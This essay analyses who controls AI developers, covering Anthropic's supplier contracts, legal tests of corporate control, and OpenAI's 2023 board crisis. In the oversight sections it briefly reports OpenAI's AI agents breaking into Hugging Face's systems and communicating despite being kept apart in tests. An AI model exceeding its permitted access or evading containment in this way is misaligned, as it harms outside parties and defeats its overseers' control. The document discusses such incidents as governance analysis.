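Some limits on AI developers come from companies that lack the votes to control them. From 2019 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI could decide which models to train but had to rent the machines from Microsoft. In January 2025 Microsoft accepted a right of first refusal instead, so OpenAI had to offer it any new computing business before going elsewhere. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up that right, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI still had to sell software developers access to its models through Microsoft's cloud until April 2026, when the two companies agreed that it could use any provider. Microsoft was also a large shareholder, but its limits on OpenAI came from contracts, and they loosened as OpenAI found other suppliers.

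Anthropic had to publish many of its contracts before it listed. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, went through the 33 exhibits it filed in October. Zinner has described how the listing changed some of the terms, and the investment firm InterCapital has summarised Amazon's. The main ones are these:

| Partner | What it provides | Conditions |
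|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $5 billion in April 2026, and up to $20 billion later | Later payments depend on milestones, and Anthropic must spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud in ten years |
| Google | Up to $10 billion more after the listing | Google can tie funding to revenue targets |
| Broadcom, a chip company | Up to $42 billion of credit | Only for chip rent, with worse terms if revenue falls short |
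| AMD, a chip company | Up to $2.5 billion more after the listing | Anthropic must receive and deploy AMD's chips |

Anthropic blacked out large parts of these agreements, including Google's revenue targets. The terms that Rijo and Zinner describe cover money, machines and dates, and leave the choice of models to Anthropic.

Broadcom's position is the most complicated, because it supplies the chips, leases them to Anthropic and offers to lend it money for the rent. Anthropic can pay some of its rent with notes, or promises to repay later. The notes carry 9% interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued in what the agreement defines as a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter, so after a year Anthropic would owe about $10.9 billion on $10 billion of notes at the normal rate and $11.4 billion at the higher one. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses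 $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, the worse terms apply if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, and Broadcom can then convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. Converting $10 billion would give it shares worth about $11.8 billion.

These terms make a choice more expensive instead of forbidding it, and they push Anthropic in a different direction from the board's cap. The board in the example wanted smaller training runs than its chief executive did. Anthropic's suppliers earn more when it rents more chips and sells more Claude, so their contracts tend to set minimums. If the trust's directors held back a profitable model for six months and revenue fell below Broadcom's threshold, they would break no rule, but Anthropic would pay more for its next notes. This is discouraging for people who hope that investors and suppliers will restrain AI developers.

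Theory would also predict a floor. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020), one party proposes a set of options, and the other either picks from the set or keeps things as they are. If the proposer wants more than the other party does, its best offer under fairly common conditions is to set a minimum. A chip supplier negotiating with a developer is in roughly the proposer's position, though it can also offer money.

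The harshest term concerns unpaid rent. According to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, Anthropic warned investors that some defaults could make much of what it owes on its leases due at once and restrict its use of Broadcom's credit. Anthropic's five-year lease of Google's AI chips alone is worth $125.2 billion. If future directors decided to stop training large models, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips.

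SpaceX could act more quickly than any of Anthropic's lenders. Capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* says SpaceX's contract to supply Anthropic with computing power runs to May 2029, but either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the capacity at more than 220,000 graphics processors and says the supplier competes with Anthropic through xAI. If Musk wanted to slow Anthropic down, he could give notice, and Anthropic would have three months to move the work elsewhere. He has a strong reason not to, because SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in revenue.

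Broadcom also has little interest in pushing Anthropic so hard that it defaults, because Broadcom would bear some of the loss. On 26 October four financial firms announced a $63 billion financing, in which a new company will buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to the press release on Broadcom's site, *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026). Broadcom has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic fails to pay, and UA.News puts its maximum liability at about $43 billion.

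Zinner points out that these contract rights do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. The company can also avoid some of the limits for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and expected to net about $117 billion from selling shares in November. For example, it can pay Broadcom's rent in cash and never issue a note. But its commitments total roughly $900 billion over about two decades, so terms that hardly matter this year could matter a great deal after a few bad years.

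### Who can say no

A supplier can restrict a developer without knowing anything about its models. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for control. Identifiable people or institutions must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or reverse the action while that can still change the outcome. They must also answer for failing to act. If nobody can reverse a decision, such as publishing a model's weights, someone must be able to prevent it.

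In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators should be much better at detecting problems than a lender or a government department, because they can see models before release and talk to the people training them. They can also challenge a decision by asking questions, warning managers or publishing what they find. But they cannot stop the company from doing anything, so they do not control it in the sense used in this section.

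Rosenbacke and colleagues compare these evaluators with bank supervisors, whom Amodei had cited as a model. A bank that dislikes a finding cannot stop paying its supervisor. The supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. They want each AI developer to accept a supervisor with similar powers. An independent body would run a shared fund, paid into by all the developers, to cover the supervisors' salaries. The supervisor could halt a short, published list of actions, such as starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. The developer would decide everything else, so the proposal amounts to a delegation set that an outsider enforces.

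Other parties pass only parts of the test. The Commerce Department could stop Fable, but it needed Amazon to detect the problem. Broadcom can make Anthropic's borrowing more expensive, but it has no obvious way to learn that a model is dangerous. Anthropic's directors come closest to passing because they can challenge and stop almost anything, but they rely on the company's staff to tell them what is wrong.

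Detection can fail even inside a company. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised traffic from its AI agents in May 2026, but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The power to stop the agents would not have been enough by itself, because a supervisor might have missed the same signs.

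The definition is more useful to people who worry about catastrophe than to people who want to know who runs a company. Someone who meets every part of it could prevent Anthropic from doing anything dangerous and still have no say in what it builds instead. Rosenbacke and colleagues are describing oversight, which is only part of what most people mean by control. They disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions, which gives them an interest in the subject. Their fifty historical examples, from the football referee to the bank supervisor, show that societies often give someone the power to say no, but they acknowledge that the examples don't show this would work on AI.

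A company could also escape a supervisor whose power comes from a contract. If a stop threatened years of work, the company could withdraw from the contract, restructure itself, or move the work to another country. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want lenders, insurers and cloud providers to make supervision a condition of doing business, which would combine an evaluator's knowledge with a supplier's power to cut off computing power. The New York clearing house, an association of banks, did something similar before the United States had a central bank, when it examined its members and expelled those that failed. But its members were exposed to one another's failures, and an AI company's suppliers may have different incentives. Google supplies computing power to Anthropic and also competes with it, so it might be too ready to find a safety reason for cutting Anthropic off. A supplier with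 no models of its own would lose sales by cutting off a customer.

### What a limit cannot do

A limit, like a veto, usually cannot make a subordinate act. A superior could in theory forbid everything except the option she wants, but in practice the subordinate can usually choose to do nothing, as the second party can in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, or do the job badly. Governments that hold golden shares, which let them veto certain decisions, have the same problem.

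Defenders of the account can reply that whoever closes an option can offer to reopen it in exchange for something. In June, the Commerce Department got promises about future models in return for lifting its stop order. Amazon's milestones work similarly, since Anthropic gets more money if it meets them. I think this reply only partly succeeds, because bargaining and payment produce the action, and the limit only gives the superior something to trade.

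Another difficulty is that a superior can only rule out options she has thought of. In the example, every option is a number between known bounds, but a real developer keeps inventing new options. If a board limits the computing power in each training run, its engineers might achieve the same result by running an existing model for longer. OpenAI's engineers tried to keep the agents in their tests apart, but the agents found ways to communicate.

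One way to control a subordinate is to list what it may do and forbid everything else. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose this for AI agents, giving each a named owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. This covers actions that nobody anticipated, but it becomes burdensome when the subordinate is a whole laboratory. Staff would have to ask permission for every new idea, and a board that judged each one would lose much of the benefit of their knowledge.

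It matters more whether the superior can change the limits when something unexpected happens. Anthropic's board can adopt a new rule immediately, but Amazon needs Anthropic to agree to a new contract. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Amazon has specific rights, and Anthropic keeps the residual rights over everything the contract leaves out. I think this is the best reason to say that a board can control a developer by setting limits, while a supplier usually only constrains it. An electricity company, for example, can cut off a factory that does not pay its bill, but we would not normally say that it controls the factory.

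Limits also fail if nobody can tell when the subordinate has crossed them. The board in the example does not know the right size for a training run, but it can see the size of the run its chief executive chose. Outsiders may see much less. Before Anthropic's prospectus became public, some potential lenders complained that they had not seen its finances in detail, and some turned the deal down, according to Semafor's *Anthropic resists sharing financial info with lenders, sources say*. A lender without that information can refuse the loan, but it would struggle to enforce a limit tied to the company's finances.

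Lenders use limits that are easy to check. In one financing of Google's chips for Anthropic, they will release their money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Counting racks of machines is much easier than checking whether a model has become dangerous or reached a level of ability named in a contract. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that outperforms people at most valuable work. Under the October 2025 terms, an independent panel of experts had to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached it, since OpenAI had an interest in the answer.

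Embedded evaluators could play a similar role for limits on safety. They cannot stop a training run, but a board that has limited what its chief executive may do needs someone other than him to report whether he is complying. Evaluators who could report directly to the directors would make the board's limits much easier to enforce, and Anthropic could arrange that without giving an outsider the power to stop anything.

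## Does a veto, or a power never used, count as control?

Several bodies of law apply only to those who control a company, so legislators, regulators and judges have had to define control. Most of their definitions count a power as control even if its holder has never used it. They differ much more over vetoes, and over whether someone with no money in a company can control it.

### How seven laws define control

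American securities law defines control as the power to "direct or cause the direction of the management and policies" of a company through votes, "by contract, or otherwise". Someone who controls a company that defrauds its investors can be liable alongside it, unless she acted in good faith and did nothing to bring the fraud about. The definition does not say whether the power must be used, and courts disagree. In Metge v. Baehler (1985), a federal appeals court in the Midwest required proof that the person had taken part in running the company, though not that she had used her power over the particular transaction. In Howard v. Everex Systems (2000), the appeals court that covers California held that investors need not prove any use of the power. A majority shareholder who took no part in running the company might therefore be liable in California but not in Missouri.

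Foreign-investment screening uses a broader test. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal departments, reviews foreign takeovers for risks to national security. Its regulations define control as the power, "whether or not exercised", to "determine, direct, or decide important matters", such as closing a research facility or dismissing senior managers. A veto can count as control, although the regulations exempt some ordinary protections for minority investors, such as the power to block a sale of all the company's assets.

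In one official example, a manager runs an investment fund for two large investors. If he alone decides everything important, only he controls the fund. If each investor can veto major investments and choose the manager's representatives on the boards of the companies the fund owns, the manager and both investors all control it.

Delaware's courts used to put a lot of weight on whether a shareholder had exercised its power. A majority shareholder always counted as a controller, but a smaller one counted only if it actually dominated the company. In Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems (1994), the French company Alcatel held 43.3% of Lynch, and one of its representatives told the other directors, "You have to do what we tell you." They gave way, and the Delaware Supreme Court treated Alcatel as the controller. In 2024 the Court of Chancery found that Elon Musk had controlled Tesla with 21.9%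 of the votes, at least when its board approved his pay. The state's Supreme Court restored the pay award in December 2025 because it thought cancelling the award was the wrong remedy.

By then the legislature had changed the test. Since March 2025, section 144 of the Delaware Code has recognised three kinds of controlling stockholder. The first holds most of the votes in director elections, the second has the right to choose directors who make up most of the board, and the third has at least a third of the votes and enough "managerial authority" to match the power of a majority holder. Musk's stake in Tesla would have been too small for the third kind. *Major Revision of Delaware General Corporation Law Upheld by Delaware Supreme Court*, a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, describes the change as replacing a judge's inquiry into the facts with a structured test.

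This definition matters to controllers because it affects how courts review their deals with the company. Traditionally, a controller who did business with the company had to prove that the price and the process were entirely fair, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Heightened Protection for Controlling Stockholder Transactions* explains. The 2025 law lets the controller avoid that review if an independent committee or a majority of the other shareholders approves the deal, unless the deal takes the company private.

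The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law against a shareholder's challenge on 27 February 2026, in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group. The ruling also covers past transactions, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* reports that the court answered two questions about the law's validity. It did not have to decide who counts as a controller under a charter as unusual as Anthropic's.

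The EU's merger regulation defines control as the "possibility of exercising decisive influence" on a business. Under the European Commission's guidance, a shareholder that can block strategic decisions has control even if it cannot impose its own. Strategic decisions are those about the budget, the business plan, major investments and senior appointments. A veto over changes to the charter or winding the company up does not give control, because minority investors usually need that protection. If two companies each own half of a joint venture and each can block its budget, both control it.

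*Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), sets out three levels of control, and the CMA can review a deal that gives the buyer any of them. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means most of the votes. The next is de facto control, the ability to control the company's policy without a controlling interest. The lowest is material influence over that policy, which a veto can provide. A veto does not amount to de facto control, which requires the ability to determine policy and not just obstruct it.

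Accountants need a definition of control to decide when a parent company must include another company's assets and debts in its own accounts. Under the international standard, IFRS 10, an investor must have power over the company, exposure to "variable returns" from it, and the ability to use that power to affect those returns. Power counts even if the investor has not yet used it, but rights that merely protect the investor do not. American standards apply a similar test of power and financial exposure to some entities. Regulators tightened that test after the energy company Enron hid debts in partnerships that it left out of its accounts.

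Nasdaq treats a listed company as controlled if one person, group or company holds more than 50% of the "voting power for the election of directors". A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

| Test | Majority of votes | Right to choose most of the board | Veto | Contract | Financial interest | Actual use |
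|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Normally enough | Normally enough | Seldom enough alone | Can be enough | Not needed | Courts disagree |
| US foreign-investment screening | Enough | Enough | Can be enough | Can be enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| Delaware, since 2025 | Enough | Enough | Not enough | Enough if it gives the right to choose most of the board | Not needed | Not needed |
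| EU merger law | Normally enough | Normally enough | Enough if it covers strategic decisions | Can be enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| UK merger law, material influence | Enough | Enough | Can be enough | Can be enough | Not needed | Not needed |
| UK merger law, de facto control | Normally gives the higher level | Normally enough | Not enough | Can be enough | Not needed | Not needed, but useful evidence |
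| International accounting | Normally enough, with returns | Normally enough, with returns | Not enough if it only protects the investor | Can be enough, with returns | Required | Not needed |
| Nasdaq | Enough | Enough, as Anthropic applies the rule | Not enough | Not enough | Not needed | Not needed |

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking at Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. It launched a formal inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced its decision the next day, according to the timetable in the CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*.

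Microsoft accepted that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA could no longer review that influence because too much time had passed. It could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, so the CMA had to decide whether Microsoft now determined OpenAI's policy or only influenced it.

Microsoft had few formal powers over OpenAI. It had invested more than $13 billion and was the largest investor, but its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for a financial investor. It could not appoint a director. Between 2019 and 2023 it had been entitled to appoint one to the board of OpenAI's non-profit parent, but it never did, and the contracts signed in 2023 left that right out. The CMA mentions the unused right only in a footnote. After Altman's return, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to the parent's board, which it gave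 up in July 2024.

Microsoft's money and computing power gave it more influence than these rights suggest. The CMA found that Microsoft had at times used its position as the main funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. Because OpenAI had to use Microsoft's cloud, it had trouble working with some companies that used other clouds. Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI consulted it about some deals with other firms. In early 2023 OpenAI raised the idea of working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI's deal with Apple did go ahead, and Microsoft seems to have been content with it.

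In December 2023, OpenAI told the CMA that Microsoft could not even materially influence it. By September 2024, when it was preparing to restructure, OpenAI was describing Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs. It also said that Microsoft was using a right over the restructuring to gain influence. The CMA classed this right as a type of investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

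The events of November 2023 were weaker evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI than they first appeared. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting Microsoft and gave it less than an hour's notice. Microsoft then hired him and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and the CMA accepted that he might not have returned without this support. But employees and executives organised the petition for his return, and most of the staff signed it. Microsoft was also consulted about the new directors, but only through Altman, and its role was not decisive. The CMA called Microsoft an influential actor but not the driver of events.

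The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" but did not currently control OpenAI's policy. It relied mainly on occasions when OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by finding other suppliers of computing power, bringing in new investors and making deals with third parties. In October 2024, for instance, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors including Microsoft and obtained $4.4 billion of credit from banks.

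This reasoning is sensible, since a company that can determine another's policy would be unlikely to let it do these things. It is less convincing on computing power, because OpenAI could go elsewhere only after Microsoft agreed to loosen its exclusive contract, and a controller might have agreed to that for its own reasons. Still, Microsoft had to bargain over the change, which suggests that it could not decide the matter alone.

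The decision covers only Microsoft's position in early 2025. The CMA gave particular weight to the loosening of the contract, which Microsoft had announced less than two months earlier. It did not decide whether Microsoft had de facto control while the contract was still exclusive. The CMA also redacted many of the examples in the published text, so outsiders cannot judge how close the case was.

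The European Commission had already reached a similar conclusion by June 2024, when Margrethe Vestager, then its competition commissioner, said that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. In its accounts, Microsoft also treats OpenAI as a company over which it has significant influence but not control.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's share offering closed on 20 November 2026, as Anthropic (2026) announced. The founders' company, Founder LLC, was due to receive its Class F share just before then. The trust already had its Class T share. No court has decided which of them controls Anthropic, but the likeliest answers under the seven laws are these:

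| Test | The trust | Founder LLC |
|---|---|---|
| US securities law | Probably, though some courts would first want it to have taken part in running the company | Probably |
| US foreign-investment screening | Yes, if it were foreign | Probably, if it were foreign |
| Delaware, since 2025 | Yes | Probably |
| EU merger law | Yes | Probably not |
| UK merger law | Probably de facto control | Probably a controlling interest |
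| International accounting | No | No |
| Nasdaq | Yes | No, as Anthropic applies the rule |

Anthropic describes itself as a controlled company under Nasdaq's rule. According to a Reuters report on KSL, the reason is the trust's power over the board. The rule's wording does not fit the company neatly, because the trust has all the votes for four directors and none for the other three. One way to apply the rule is to give each seat equal weight, and the trust then has four sevenths, or 57%, of the voting power for the election of directors. Founder LLC has 50.1% of the votes for the other three seats, or about 21% of the total.

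Anthropic said it would use the exemption only for its nominating and governance committee, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The trust's power over the board therefore allows Daniela Amodei to sit on that committee.

Anthropic probably has two controllers under Delaware's definition. The trust qualifies because it chooses most of the directors, and Founder LLC probably qualifies because it has most of the votes in the general election of directors, even though that election fills only three seats. If Founder LLC or its members sold something valuable to Anthropic, a shareholder could argue that the deal needed approval from an independent committee or the other shareholders. The trust is unlikely to face such a complaint, because its share has no economic rights and it has little reason to do business with the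 company.

Under EU merger law, probably only the trust would count as controlling Anthropic. The founders can block a merger or a change to the charter, but the Commission usually treats such vetoes as protection for an investor. With three of the seven board seats, they cannot block the budget or the business plan. In practice there is nothing to review under either merger regime, because neither the trust nor Founder LLC appears to own another business that Anthropic could combine with.

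Accountants would probably find that nobody controls Anthropic, because nobody has both power over the business and returns from it. The trust has power but no returns. Founder LLC's share has no economic rights either, although its members own Class A shares personally. Accountants would consider the founders together with their company because they act on one another's behalf, but the trust would still choose the board that directs the business. Amazon has a larger financial interest than all the founders combined but almost no power. At OpenAI, the Foundation has both power and returns, because it chooses the whole board and owns a large stake.

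The trust would also lose its claim to power under IFRS 10 if one other party could remove it at will, because it would then look like an agent for that party. If Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can overrule the trust together, neither group can do it alone, so the trust is more than an agent.

Anthropic can therefore have two controllers at once, partly because the laws use different words and partly because different people control different decisions. The trust has the final say on releasing a model, the founders have the final say on a shareholder proposal, and a merger needs both. It is fairly clear who can bring about each of these decisions, and the question "who controls Anthropic?" is hard to answer mainly because it doesn't specify one.

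The founders' side of this arrangement can end, but Lichtenberg reports that the trust's share has no expiry date. He and International Business Times both report that Class F lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days, a threshold one lower than in Libnanews' account. The employees' Class E shares lapse with it. This could leave the trust stronger than it looks today, because employees whose votes might help overrule it would lose those votes when the founders lose theirs. The unpublished trust agreement may still give other shareholders some way to remove the trust.

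### Why the laws give different answers

The laws differ largely because each guards against a different harm. Merger law protects competition, and a firm with a veto over a rival's budget can weaken that rival without being able to run it. Delaware's rules protect shareholders from a controller who stands on both sides of a deal, and a veto seldom helps anyone push through an unfair deal. Accounting rules are meant to stop investors from being misled about a group's debts and profits, so a trust that earns nothing from Anthropic has no reason to put Anthropic's revenue in its own accounts.

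The timing of a decision matters too. Officials who screen a foreign investment or a merger have to decide before the buyer has done much with its new power. If they waited to see it used, a foreign owner might already have copied an AI developer's weights. Judges in a fraud case are judging past conduct, so they can reasonably ask what the defendant did. A trustee who had never dealt with the company's finances could fairly object to paying for a false statement in its accounts.

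Lawmakers also consider the drawbacks of calling too many people controllers. Delaware's legislature set a minimum of a third of the votes partly so that large shareholders would know whether the law treated them as controllers. Congress, by contrast, expanded foreign-investment review in 2018, but without widening the definition of control. It let the committee review some smaller stakes in companies with sensitive technology, for example where a foreign investor gets a board observer or access to technical information. The British approach of recognising a level below control similarly lets officials take a supplier's influence seriously without treating the supplier as if it ran the company.

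Companies usually have reasons to deny that anyone controls them, because control brings liability, reviews and extra approvals. Under Nasdaq's rule, though, controlled companies get an exemption, so they have a reason to say they are controlled. A company's description of its own structure is therefore weak evidence of control unless we know which law or rule it was addressing.

The definitions strongly suggest that control does not require a financial stake. Only the accounting test requires one, for reasons that have little to do with who decides what a company does. The definitions also suggest that a power counts even if it is never used, with some American fraud cases as the main exception. The trust will still be Anthropic's controller under Delaware's definition and Nasdaq's rule even if it never removes a director.

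Whether a veto counts as control is open to argument and depends on what the veto covers. Suppose a cloud company bought a stake in an AI developer along with the right to block any model release. The Commission would probably treat this as control, because releases are central to the developer's business plan. The British regulator would probably find material influence, and Delaware's definition would not cover it. A right to block the sale of the whole company would be weaker evidence of control under all three, even though it might be worth more to an investor.

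None of these laws was written to decide whether a government controls a company when it can give that company orders. The Commission's merger guidance comes closest. Under it, powers that a state uses as a public authority to protect the public interest don't count as control unless they give the state decisive influence over the business. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June would probably not count as control. The promises about future models that the department obtained in return are harder to classify, because they gave officials a continuing say in what the company releases.

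## Does formal power hold when it is used?

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They had a clear legal right to do so, because they controlled the non-profit and it controlled the whole organisation. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted him out had agreed to leave the board. The employees and investors who got him reinstated had no power to vote on the matter, appoint a director or give the board orders.

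All four accounts of control begin with a right. OpenAI's experience suggests that people who understand the work and can take it elsewhere may defeat whoever holds that right. That would matter a great deal for an AI developer whose safeguards rest on a power nobody has used yet.

### Why an uninformed board says yes

Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior, such as a board, hires a subordinate, such as a chief executive, to find a project and carry it out. The superior can always overrule the subordinate, and Aghion and Tirole ask when the superior would want to.

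Suppose the board must choose one of three projects that look alike until someone studies them. One would earn $100 million, one would break even and one would lose $1 billion. The chief executive studies them and proposes his favourite, which may be the one that suits his career. He never favours the project that would lose $1 billion, and there is a 60% chance that his favourite is the best one for the company. Aghion and Tirole call this chance the congruence between the board and the chief executive.

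Directors who have not studied the projects would lose $300 million on average by picking one at random, and would earn nothing by picking none. Approving the chief executive's proposal earns $60 million on average, so they approve it, knowing that he proposes the wrong project four times in ten. They still have formal authority, but he has real authority. Directors who have done their own research can pick the best project whatever he proposes.

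Let E be the chance that the board learns the facts, e the chance that the chief executive does, B the value of the best project and α the congruence. Before counting the cost of its own research, the board gains on average

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

It looks as if more research by the board must help, but e falls as E rises. The chief executive's own research gets him his favourite only when the board is uninformed, so the more likely the board is to overrule him, the less reason he has to do any. Suppose research costs him be²/2, where b is what he gains from getting his favourite. He then does best by choosing e = 1 − E, with these results:

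| Chance the board learns the facts | Chance the chief executive does | Board's average gain | Gain if his effort had not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $60.0 million | $60 million |
| 20% | 80% | $58.4 million | $68 million |
| 50% | 50% | $65.0 million | $80 million |
| 80% | 20% | $82.4 million | $92 million |

In this example, a board that learns the facts in one matter out of five does slightly worse than a board that never investigates. A board has to learn the facts in more than a third of matters before investigating makes it better off, even without counting the time it spends. This result applies to work where the superior wants new ideas. Aghion and Tirole accept that closer checking makes people behave better where everyone knows in advance what bad behaviour looks like, as with embezzlement. A board that checks whether its staff ran a required safety test therefore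 risks much less than one that second-guesses their research plans.

A superior is also more likely to approve an urgent project, because investigating it would cause delay. If the two want very different things, the subordinate has a reason to withhold what he knows, since an informed superior is more likely to overrule him.

OpenAI's board had formal power over the company before November 2023, but Helen Toner, then a director, was used to the board knowing little. She was not surprised to learn about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson and Lopatto (2026) reported from her testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Former directors and executives also said that Sam Altman, the chief executive, resisted the board's oversight. Altman replied that there had been misunderstandings and that he had not tried to deceive anyone, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

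The directors acted after insiders gave them information. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of persistent lying and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, according to *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony from October 2025. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

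The theory explains what happened next less well, because its basic version leaves out resignation. In that version, the superior's choices never leave the subordinate worse off than he would be with no project, so he has no reason to quit. Aghion and Tirole note that a right to quit would matter if the superior's choice could hurt the subordinate badly. Most of OpenAI's staff thought their board had made that kind of choice, and they could all leave at once.

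### Five days in November

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it unfeasible while most of the board was friendly to Altman. Three directors left during 2023, leaving Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman, Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of directors remove any director without warning, and four of these six now wanted Altman out.

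On Friday 17 November the directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, told him on a video call and published a statement saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company that day. According to Lopatto (2026), the directors had not heard either man's side or consulted any investor or customer. Altman testified that he told them a blog post was a terrible way to announce it and would cause chaos. They replied that it was too late to stop. Murati became interim chief executive.

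Over the weekend, OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that letting this happen would be consistent with OpenAI's mission. The directors also talked to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy with the idea and the other directors were more open to it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks ended almost at once. Meanwhile, Fortune (2023) reported that investors led by Microsoft were pressing for Altman's return.

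On Sunday the directors negotiated with Altman but instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video service Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group, and it offered jobs to the rest of OpenAI's staff.

By the end of Monday, 745 of about 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever was one of them. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* that he had publicly said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

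Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would chair a new board. Its other members would be the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only director kept from the old board. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman agreed to an investigation.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The lawyers traced the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, and did not find that worries about product safety or OpenAI's finances had caused it. They found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise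 the company. Altman rejoined the board the day OpenAI published the summary, along with three new directors.

### What the board's power was worth

A sceptic can read these events as proof that the board's power was empty. The directors used their strongest right as their bylaws allowed, and people with no formal standing reversed the result within a week.

The timing supports part of this. Investors and executives had been pushing for Altman's return since Saturday, but the directors appointed Shear instead and gave way only after the staff letter. Even after Sutskever changed his mind, the other three directors could still outvote him, and nothing in OpenAI's rules required them to take Altman back.

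The directors could have carried on with Shear and almost no staff. Toner's remark about the mission shows that at least one director took this possibility seriously. But letting OpenAI collapse would probably not have stopped its work. Microsoft had the money, the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have resumed much of their research there. Sutskever testified that he feared the instability would destroy the company and called his vote to reinstate Altman a "Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). The directors could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep the laboratory running without him, and their threat to close it was weak because Microsoft was ready to continue its work.

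Others blame the directors for using a real power badly. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. He had not spoken to most of the people named in his memo, and said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. He had also expected the staff not to feel strongly either way. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described the dismissal as "amateur city" and said he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candour, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Courthouse News reported that he thought a director should have called him first.

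The directors had trouble explaining the dismissal partly because no single act had led to it. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports McCauley's testimony that "smaller interactions gave me real doubt" about whether she could trust Altman. Many small doubts can justify removing a chief executive, but they are hard to explain in a short statement to frightened staff.

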